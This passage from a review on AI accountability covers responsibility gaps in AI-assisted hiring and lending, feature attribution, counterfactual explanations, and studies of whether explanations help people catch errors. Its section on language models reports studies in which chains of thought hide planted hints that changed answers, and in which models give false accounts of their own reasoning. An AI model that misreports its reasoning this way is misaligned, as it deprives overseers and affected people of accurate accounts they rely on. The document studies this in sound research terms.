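John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that the demand for explainable AI sets a double standard, because bias and motivated reasoning (arguing towards the conclusion one wants) make human decisions at least as opaque as AI decisions. If Herbert had rejected April without any software, he might sincerely have cited her lack of experience when he was really put off by her accent. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues agree in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards.

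Others have extended the comparison to developers. The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whom *Mele's Digital Zygote* quotes and criticises, points out that healthy adults also fail to give adequate reasons for their decisions. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that developers of opaque scientific systems can be responsible for how those systems process information. He adds that scientists who work without AI also risk error whenever they generalise from evidence. If people can be responsible despite these limits, perhaps someone can be responsible for a decision without knowing how the AI reached its recommendation.

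*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* objects that critics who point out that doctors' judgement is opaque too assume this opacity is acceptable. Perhaps doctors should explain themselves more, which would also remove the inconsistency between what is expected of them and what is expected of AI.

The comparison also leaves out that a person can be blamed for their hidden reasoning. Suppose Herbert rejects April on the advice of a colleague who is secretly prejudiced. Herbert may have an excuse, but the colleague does not, and April can resent her, demand an apology and call for her dismissal. If the advice came from a model, there may be nobody April can blame in this way.

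People can examine another person's explanation even when it is flawed. Buijsman suspects that people would not bother to explain important decisions to one another unless doing so improved those decisions.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanations from people with explanations from computer systems. A doctor can explain a diagnosis months later without having planned to, but her account may be inaccurate or shaped by social pressure. Engineers can explain a computer system's old decision only if its designers arranged to store the necessary data. If they did, engineers can run the same case again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a doctor. In the United States, juries do not have to explain their verdicts, partly so that jurors will not favour popular verdicts over correct ones, a concern that does not apply to a model.

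They recommend that, for now, AI systems should have to explain a decision wherever a human decision-maker would legally have to. Otherwise people could avoid their existing duties by using a machine. A single standard for humans and AI therefore does not free the bank from explaining its decisions. It does rule out demands for a complete account of a neural network's calculations, since nobody expects a loan officer to describe the activity in her brain. But neither Coeckelbergh nor Baum and colleagues ask for more than the main reasons.

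### Too many responsible people

Perhaps the bakery owner's problem is that too many people are responsible for the decision to refuse her. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), rejects the idea that the people who build and use AI systems often cannot be held responsible for the harm those systems cause. He is concerned with answerability rather than blameworthiness. In his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

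Kiener's model case comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. He is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. They have a right to ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who has failed to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and once he has hit a child, the next best thing includes answering to the family. Kiener presents this as the best account of such cases, but says the argument is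 not conclusive.

He then replaces the driver with an AI system. Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, and the tyres slip. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

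Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan must answer for the crash, along with any testers, designers and consultants who contributed to it. Sharing answerability does not reduce it for anyone, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer. An engineer whose faulty backup system never ran would not have to answer for the crash, because her system did not contribute to it.

This abundance creates a dilemma because the victims cannot question everyone, but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener's solution is for someone in a suitable position to take responsibility voluntarily, which gives the victims permission to turn to her. A company could presumably name such a person before anything goes wrong.

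*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* objects to accounts like Kiener's that causing a harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The objection is weaker against Kiener than against others, because he also requires a duty to guard against the harm. Baum and colleagues would say that April still has nobody to blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, it is unclear what blame would add, except where their answers revealed a fault. Baum and colleagues would reply that blame adds a stronger motive to take care. Kiener says that answerability also encourages diligence, but he doesn't show that it does so as well as blame would.

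The content of the answers is a harder problem for Kiener. He insists that being answerable does not require a sophisticated account of what happened. This works for the lorry driver, because the parents already know how their child died and want to hear that he took care. April, however, wants to know why she was rejected. The developers can describe their tests, and Herbert can say that he trusted the accreditation, but none of them can tell her whether her race counted against her.

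### Would an explanation restore responsibility?

Herbert may need an explanation before he can take responsibility, but having one may not be enough. Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped distinguish the four responsibility gaps, wrote in 2024 that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* quotes this view and agrees that explanations are not the whole solution, but holds that responsibility for decisions made with AI advice often depends on access to the system's reasons.

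Critics who take this line can accept that people must know what they are doing, but they doubt that the available explanations provide that knowledge. Robbins compares a post hoc explanation to a translation from a language nobody speaks. He argues that machine learning is useful because it finds patterns that people cannot put into words, so nobody can tell how well an explanation in words captures them. He also compares a post hoc method to an outside committee that tries to work out why a hiring committee chose someone by looking at the applications and the result, without talking to the hiring committee. He concludes that these explanations have no ethical value, though they may give scientists ideas to test.

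People can check some explanations without understanding the pattern behind the output, so that conclusion is too strong. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose changing a fact in the application and seeing whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is correct. If the bank cites a short trading history in its letter, an auditor can lengthen the history and run the application again. But this test works only for factors that somebody has thought of, and Robbins is right that a model may use a combination of features that nobody would recognise as a proxy for race.

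Even an accurate explanation of why the system ranked April last may not help Herbert predict how it will treat the next applicant, and it does not give him the time to investigate or the authority to overrule the system. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* reports the worry that explanations give systems an undeserved "aura of reliability". Explanations may also direct blame at the wrong people, a danger discussed in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022).

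Babic and Cohen argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that explainability should meet certain conditions before anyone treats it as a moral requirement, let alone a legal one. In their view, current methods often fail these conditions and possibly cannot meet them.

Baum and colleagues can accept much of this criticism, because they already insist that an explanation be faithful. But if no method can supply what Herbert needs, their argument no longer supports adding explanation software to the company's hiring system. Instead, it supports keeping opaque systems out of such decisions, or at least not letting them recommend whom to reject, which is close to what Robbins wanted.

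### Statistics and proofs

Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider statistical evidence about a system's performance and theoretical guarantees about its behavior as alternatives to explanation. They point out that explanations cost money and can lead to worse decisions, for instance when a manager drops the best option because another is easier to defend.

Statistical evidence can show that an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, or that a bank approves more loans for men than for women in similar circumstances. It can also reveal problems that no single explanation would. Robbins mentions a skin-cancer system that performs poorly on dark skin. The system does not count skin colour for or against a diagnosis, so a list of its reasons might not reveal the problem, but comparing its error rates across skin colours would.

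But Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that statistics cannot settle who is to blame in a particular case. People using statistics must also agree in advance on what counts as a good outcome, and they often have to wait until some harm has occurred.

A theoretical guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will behave in a specified way. People rely on such proofs when they use encryption. Similarly, nobody can tell a losing lottery player why her number didn't come up, but she can accept the result if the draw followed the rules. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, such guarantees are the strongest form of accountability, but they are available only when both the problem and the solution can be stated precisely. A requirement such as "treat every applicant fairly" is too vague to be guaranteed this way.

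In 2017, Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a cryptographic method for organisations to prove they had followed a rule without publishing it. Before accepting applications, the bank publishes a coded fingerprint of its scoring rule. The fingerprint does not reveal the rule, but the bank cannot later change the rule without being caught. When it refuses the bakery owner, it issues a mathematical proof that the original rule, applied to her data, produced her score. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the rule.

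This would reassure her that nobody had changed the rule to keep her out, and the bank could keep its trade secrets. But the proof would be just as valid if the rule penalised bakeries in poor neighbourhoods, so someone would still have to judge whether the rule was fair.

These tools are most useful for questioning the people who built, bought or ran the system. Good statistics can show that the executive should never have chosen it, and a failed proof can show that the bank did not apply its own rule. Such evidence weakens the case for holding a human in the loop solely responsible. But the tools do not show Herbert whether he is about to discriminate against April, or the bakery owner why she was refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend explanation when the goals are unclear and the inputs may be wrong. The bakery owner's case fits that description if the bank's file still lists a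 debt she has repaid.

Liability is the kind of responsibility that depends least on explanation, because the law can require a company to pay for a harm even if nobody establishes why it occurred. The table shows how each kind of responsibility is affected when nobody can explain a particular decision.

| Kind of responsibility | Does it survive without an explanation? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness for a wrong hidden in the recommendation | Usually not, if the decider had good reason to trust the system | Herbert unknowingly follows a biased ranking |
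| Blameworthiness for earlier carelessness | Yes | A developer skips the tests for racial bias |
| Answerability for one's own part in the harm | Yes, according to Kiener, even without fault | Carol describes how she tested the car's software |
| Answerability for the reasons behind the decision | Only if the decider had sufficient reasons of her own | An insurance employee examines a claim without AI and refuses it |
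| Liability | Yes, where the law does not require proof of fault | A manufacturer compensates someone injured by a badly designed product |

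## What can explanation methods show, and are their explanations true?

Before Herbert can answer for rejecting April, he has to find out why the model ranked her low. His company could switch to a model simple enough for him to read. If it keeps an opaque one, an analyst can estimate how much each fact about April contributed to her score, or look for changes to her application that would have put her on the shortlist. If the system is a language model, Herbert can also ask it to explain the ranking. These methods address different questions, and some of the explanations they produce are false.

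### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is one a person can follow from the inputs to the output, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds a few points for each fact. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use such models for serious decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An interpretable model's explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself.

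Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the commercial software that US judges consult about the risk of reoffending. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, which use only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. Needing more information also leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they would notice the omission if they could read the model.

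Like Buijsman, Rudin doubts that a readable model has to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns such as income or years of trading. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more, because it exposed errors in the data. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition, but thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models too. Her argument is therefore stronger for the bakery owner's loan than for a system that reads medical scans. Readable models also face a commercial obstacle, since a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy.

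Rudin also claims that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". She argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, the bank could use the explanation and throw the model away. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of applicants get a wrong explanation, and nobody knows which tenth. The first part of this argument doesn't show that explanations must be wrong, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require only that a faithful explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to produce the output.

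Rudin's objection to the word "explanation" is harder to answer. Some methods build a second model that imitates the first model's outputs, and even an accurate imitation may use different facts. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions from race. A defendant would then hear that he scored badly because he is Black, although the first model never used his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it investigated COMPAS in 2016. She would rather call such results "summaries of predictions".

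### Dividing up the score

Feature attribution gives each fact about a person a number for how much it contributed to one output. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published a popular method, LIME, in 2016. An analyst using LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs them through the model. She then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula adds up the facts, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the coefficients are the explanation. Like a straight line touching a curve, the formula approximates the model near the original application but may be badly wrong for applications that differ more from it.

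SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows an idea from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. In 1953 he worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among the partners. Here the partners are the facts in the application. The analyst starts with a reference applicant and replaces her details with the real applicant's, one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. Since the order of the replacements affects the result, she averages over all possible orders. The share of fact *i* is:

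$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* facts, and *S* is any group of them that the analyst has already replaced. *v*(*S*) is the model's output at that stage, so the square brackets contain the change in output from adding fact *i* to the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. With 20 facts there are more than a million possible groups, so the software usually estimates the result from a sample.

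The sum is easy to do by hand with two facts. Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 25%.

| Income | Debt | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's | Reference applicant's | 10% | Approve |
| Real applicant's | Reference applicant's | 16% | Approve |
| Reference applicant's | Real applicant's | 20% | Approve |
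| Real applicant's | Real applicant's | 36% | Refuse |

If the analyst replaces the income first, the risk rises 6 points, from 10% to 16%. If she replaces it after the debt, the risk rises 16 points, from 20% to 36%. Income's share is the average, 11 points. For debt, the two increases are 10 and 20 points, so its share is 15 points. The two shares add up to the 26 points by which the real applicant's risk exceeds the reference applicant's.

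The loan officer can now tell the applicant that his debt counted for more than his income. But the shares do not show that the two facts interact. On their own, the income adds 6 points and the debt adds 10. The remaining 10 points appear only when a low income and a large debt occur together, and the formula splits them equally. A model that always added 11 points for this income and 15 for this debt would produce identical shares. Baum and colleagues want Herbert to know whether one fact changed how much another counted, and he cannot learn this from ordinary Shapley values.

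The shares also depend on which reference applicant the bank chooses. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) warns that a fact can be relevant with one reference value and irrelevant with another. Suppose the bank chooses a woman with the same debt as the real applicant but a higher income, so that her risk is 20%. Income now accounts for all 16 points of the difference, and debt for none. Both sets of shares are correct, but they come from comparisons with different people.

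### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations for automated decisions in a 2018 article. Someone can produce one without understanding the model, by changing the inputs and running the model again.

The applicant in the table has two simple counterfactuals. His risk would be 20% with the reference applicant's income and his own debt, and 16% with her debt and his own income. Either change alone would get the loan approved, even though attribution gave debt the larger share. These results are consistent because the attribution divides up the 26 points, while the counterfactuals show which changes would bring his risk below the cut-off.

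Now suppose the bank lowers the cut-off to 15%. The shares are still 11 and 15, because they depend on the predicted risk and not on the cut-off. But neither change is enough any more, because 16% and 20% are both above 15%. An applicant who learns that debt was the main reason, reduces it to the reference level and reapplies will be refused again.

Neither method can show that the refusal was justified. The debt on file may be one he has repaid, or people with his income and debt may default less often than the model predicts. The bank might also have no good reason to set the cutoff at 25%. It would need evidence about past loans to defend its rule.

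*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that true explanations often give useless advice when several rules apply at once. In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A small language model explains that the assets are too high and cites the correct regulation. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

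Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that can check whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse a refusal. Three of the sets cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the others control access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when a refusal had two or more reasons, changing the facts behind just one of them almost never reversed it. Twenty language models then explained refusals that the rules had produced. When a refusal had several reasons, the leading commercial models named facts that, if changed, could reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of cases, and the smallest models did so in 23% to 70%. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

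Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not catch these failures. Three language models acting as judges gave high marks for correctness to between 84% and 89% of the explanations, including many that would have left the person no better off. Asking for every reason from the start worked better, and considerably improved the results of most of the smaller models. The rules exclude some applicants for something they cannot change, such as their citizenship, and a good explanation would tell them that no advice would help.

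### When methods disagree

Two analysts can explain the same loan refusal differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often encountered such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy given as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another.

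Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants by 20 facts each, and another described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven facts each. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed even more about the loan applicants, possibly because there were more facts to rank. On photographs, however, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered.

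The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Conflicting explanations are not necessarily false. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". Some measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a fact, whereas Shapley values compare the fact with a reference value. A conflict shows a fault only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitively desirable properties, so better software will not end the disagreement.

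This defence does little to help the bakery owner. The bank's letter may give her short trading history as the main reason when another accepted method would have identified her debts, and she has no way of knowing that the bank could choose between methods. People who control a model can also manipulate its explanations, for example to make a biased model look fair.

### What language models write about their answers

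A language model can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which are easier for Herbert to use than a list of numbers. Many models also generate intermediate steps before the answer, called a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people often treat it as one. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and found that 21.7% depended on the text being a true account of the model's reasoning, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

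Researchers test such accounts by introducing something that influences the model's answer and checking whether the account mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead argued for whichever answer the model had chosen.

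Those models are now very old, and they were not reasoning models. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Young (2026) reports their results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had influenced the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so greater detail did not indicate faithfulness.

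Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured this answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the wrong answer in 10,276 cases. A separate language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

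Acknowledgement of the hint was most common for the stolen answer key, at 79.4%, but fell to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer. This order should worry companies, because a hiring system is much more likely to encounter a senior manager's opinion or a record of a previous decision than a stolen answer key.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Classifying the same cases differently gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns against relying on single runs, since a model can give different answers to identical inputs.

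People who see only the final answer may learn even less. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that sent applicants only the final answer would leave out most of these references, even if its own staff could read them.

Tests with planted hints are designed to find failures, so they say little about how useful an ordinary explanation is. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the benefit instead. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Other models then had to predict what the first model would answer about a similar person, both with and without its explanation.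 The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained some information about the model itself, beyond plausible reasons that any good writer could have supplied.

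But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do if it would kill four men by continuing and four women by swerving. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An explanation like this would be especially harmful to April, since it presents a decision that depended on sex as the result of a neutral principle. But this case does not seem typical. In a test of predicting people's incomes, explanations misled more often when the person's education or occupation changed, but no more often when sex or race did.

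Herbert can check some stated reasons against April's CV. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried something similar with small models, using possible answers to quiz questions as the "candidates" instead of job applicants. The models had to name a fact missing from the profile of an option they rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. A second group showed no clear difference, so the experiment leaves open how often the stated reasons affect the choice.

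### Looking inside the model

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers also study a model's calculations directly, to try to identify which parts of the network respond to which concepts and how those parts combine to produce an output. This work has shown that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic's researchers found that it relied partly on a memorised shortcut for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". Asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues cite this as an example of an explanation that omits part of the real cause.

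Explaining a hiring recommendation this way would be much harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers may find one real pathway to an output without knowing how many others contributed. Most current methods for tracing these pathways explain a single token (a word or part of a word), whereas an assessment of April might contain hundreds. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the successful explanations have come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. It is also often unclear how to use the findings. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) reports that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a workshop on making such research useful drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being useful enough.

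*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools of this kind help to explain behaviour that nobody planned. The researchers collected odd responses by language models and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Google's Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers replaced the misleading names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. An AI agent then read the original conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the response. Some versions of the agent could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity.

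None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, in which researchers had trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Everyday behaviour seems harder to explain, and business decisions are closer to everyday behaviour than to a trained quirk.

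Two leading research teams have adopted more modest goals. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. A year later Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now concentrates on monitoring models and investigating the causes of misbehaviour. Lindsey adds that reading chains of thought may become less informative, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

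Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the individual units in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, research on model internals may advance much faster than the larger teams expect. But a bank would still have to find out which units, in which combination, led to the bakery owner being refused.

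A company that must justify a single decision can look inside the model and may find grounds to suspect, for instance, that a stated reason was not the real one. But current methods cannot fully explain why the model made its recommendation. Many companies also have no access to the model's internal workings because they use it over the internet.

Changing one fact and rerunning the case, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose, is usually more practical. Karvonen and colleagues' investigations each involved five to 15 experiments and cost one or two US dollars. If the company has kept the original application and the same version of the model, Herbert could have someone remove the name of April's university and run her application 30 times. If she reaches the shortlist in nearly all of those runs but hardly ever when the name is included, he knows that the university counted against her. He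 would still have to work out why, and whether it should have.

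## Do explanations help people catch errors, and do they change who is blamed?

Rerunning April's application 30 times could settle one disputed case, but Herbert cannot do that for every candidate. Usually he will have only the system's recommendation and whatever explanation appears beside it. Baum and colleagues assume that a good explanation enables him to notice a bad recommendation. Researchers have tested similar assumptions by giving people a task and an AI adviser that sometimes makes mistakes, and showing explanations to only some of them. They look mainly for over-reliance, or accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong.

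### People and AI together

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight early experiments in which people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In all eight, the AI alone would have been right more often than the person and the AI together. In one, people guessing strangers' income brackets were right 65% of the time on their own and 73% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time. People would have improved by simply following the AI more often, whether or not they understood the explanations.

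Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions like those on US law school admission tests. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, and on the reviews the extra bonus began at 90%, so nobody could win it by copying the AI. One group worked without the AI. Another saw the AI's answer and confidence level, and several more also saw explanations. These were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and, for the logic questions, short arguments for the AI's answer written by one of the researchers. Each group had about 100 people.

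People who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews they were right 89% of the time, while people working alone were right 82% of the time. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any task. With the simplest kind of explanation, accuracy on the beer reviews was 88%.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, which helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. The book reviews were a partial exception. Highlighting the AI's evidence in them improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people found most of its mistakes easy to spot.

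The researchers also tried showing evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with doubtful advice, but did not make their final answers significantly more accurate. Yet on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the best version of this approach found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score. A company that asks its managers whether they find an explanation tool helpful may therefore learn little about whether it helps them catch mistakes.

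The bank's loan officer could not tell from a confidence score of 84% that the system had marked the bakery down for its postcode, and could not give the score to the owner as a reason. If accuracy were all that mattered, the bank could show the officer only the score and save the cost of explanations.

The AI in these experiments is old, and today's language models would answer far more of the logic questions correctly. But their explanations look much like the ones Bansal and colleagues wrote, which argued fluently for an answer that might be wrong. On the logic questions, such arguments made people less accurate when the AI was mistaken. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people may not get better at catching the ones that remain. The recruiters in the study Buijsman cites were less careful with the more accurate system.

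### Clinicians and biased models

People paid a few dollars to sort beer reviews may try less hard than professionals treating patients. Between April 2022 and January 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. An AI model gave estimates for six of the patients, and the researchers had made it systematically biased for three of those six. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which are common for medical scans.

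| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy, from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | up 2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | down 9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about two of the eleven lost points. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Explanations may therefore have helped somewhat, but clinicians who had them still did much worse than they had with no AI. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour accounts for this by saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

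This experiment is the closest to April's case, because the system that ranked her was also biased. It does not refute Baum and colleagues, because they require explanations that give reasons, and an image that marks part of a lung does not do that. But such images are the kind of explanation many hospitals can get.

Other medical studies have had similar results, though few are strong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. This second increase was not significant. Explanations did improve accuracy in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth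 strep throat screening*, but all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it could not test whether people would catch errors.

### When checking is easy

Explanations help people catch errors if they make checking much easier than doing the task unaided. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who over-rely on AI have often roughly calculated that checking isn't worth the effort, since accepting the advice takes none and the AI is usually right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, few people will bother to read it.

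They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

The highlighted route did not noticeably reduce over-reliance on small and medium-sized mazes, but it did on the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. People also chose the right exit more often on those. The same route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it on the maze themselves. The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but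 the group was too small to prove much.

In a study of 114 people, paying 50 cents instead of one cent for a correct answer also reduced over-reliance on the AI. This gives some support to Baum and colleagues' claim that managers take more care when they have something to lose.

Mazes are unusual because anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Some explanations of hiring recommendations are nearly as easy to check. For example, Herbert can compare a claim about April's experience with her CV. A postcode is harder to check, like the written directions, because people have to think about it to notice the bias. The loan officer with three minutes per file will probably not do so.

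These experiments suggest that the argument for explanations also needs evidence that people can use them to catch errors. Baum and colleagues say that an explanation can put Herbert in a position to know that he is discriminating. But if most trained managers miss the bias given the same explanation and the same amount of time, he was hardly in that position, and it would be unfair to blame him. A company could test this by planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many its managers catch.

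### Could explanations shield developers?

If the explanation is good enough and Herbert ignores it, Baum and colleagues would blame him, but other people might blame someone else. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* argues that post hoc explanations may shift blame from the developer to the AI system and the affected person.

People often judge a wrongdoer by the reasons behind the act. One argument is that if an AI system appears to give reasons for refusing a loan, it will seem to act on reasons, and so people will see it as something to blame. It may also seem more capable than a system that gives no explanation, and people tend to blame those who could have prevented a harm. But an AI system cannot suffer a penalty or compensate anyone.

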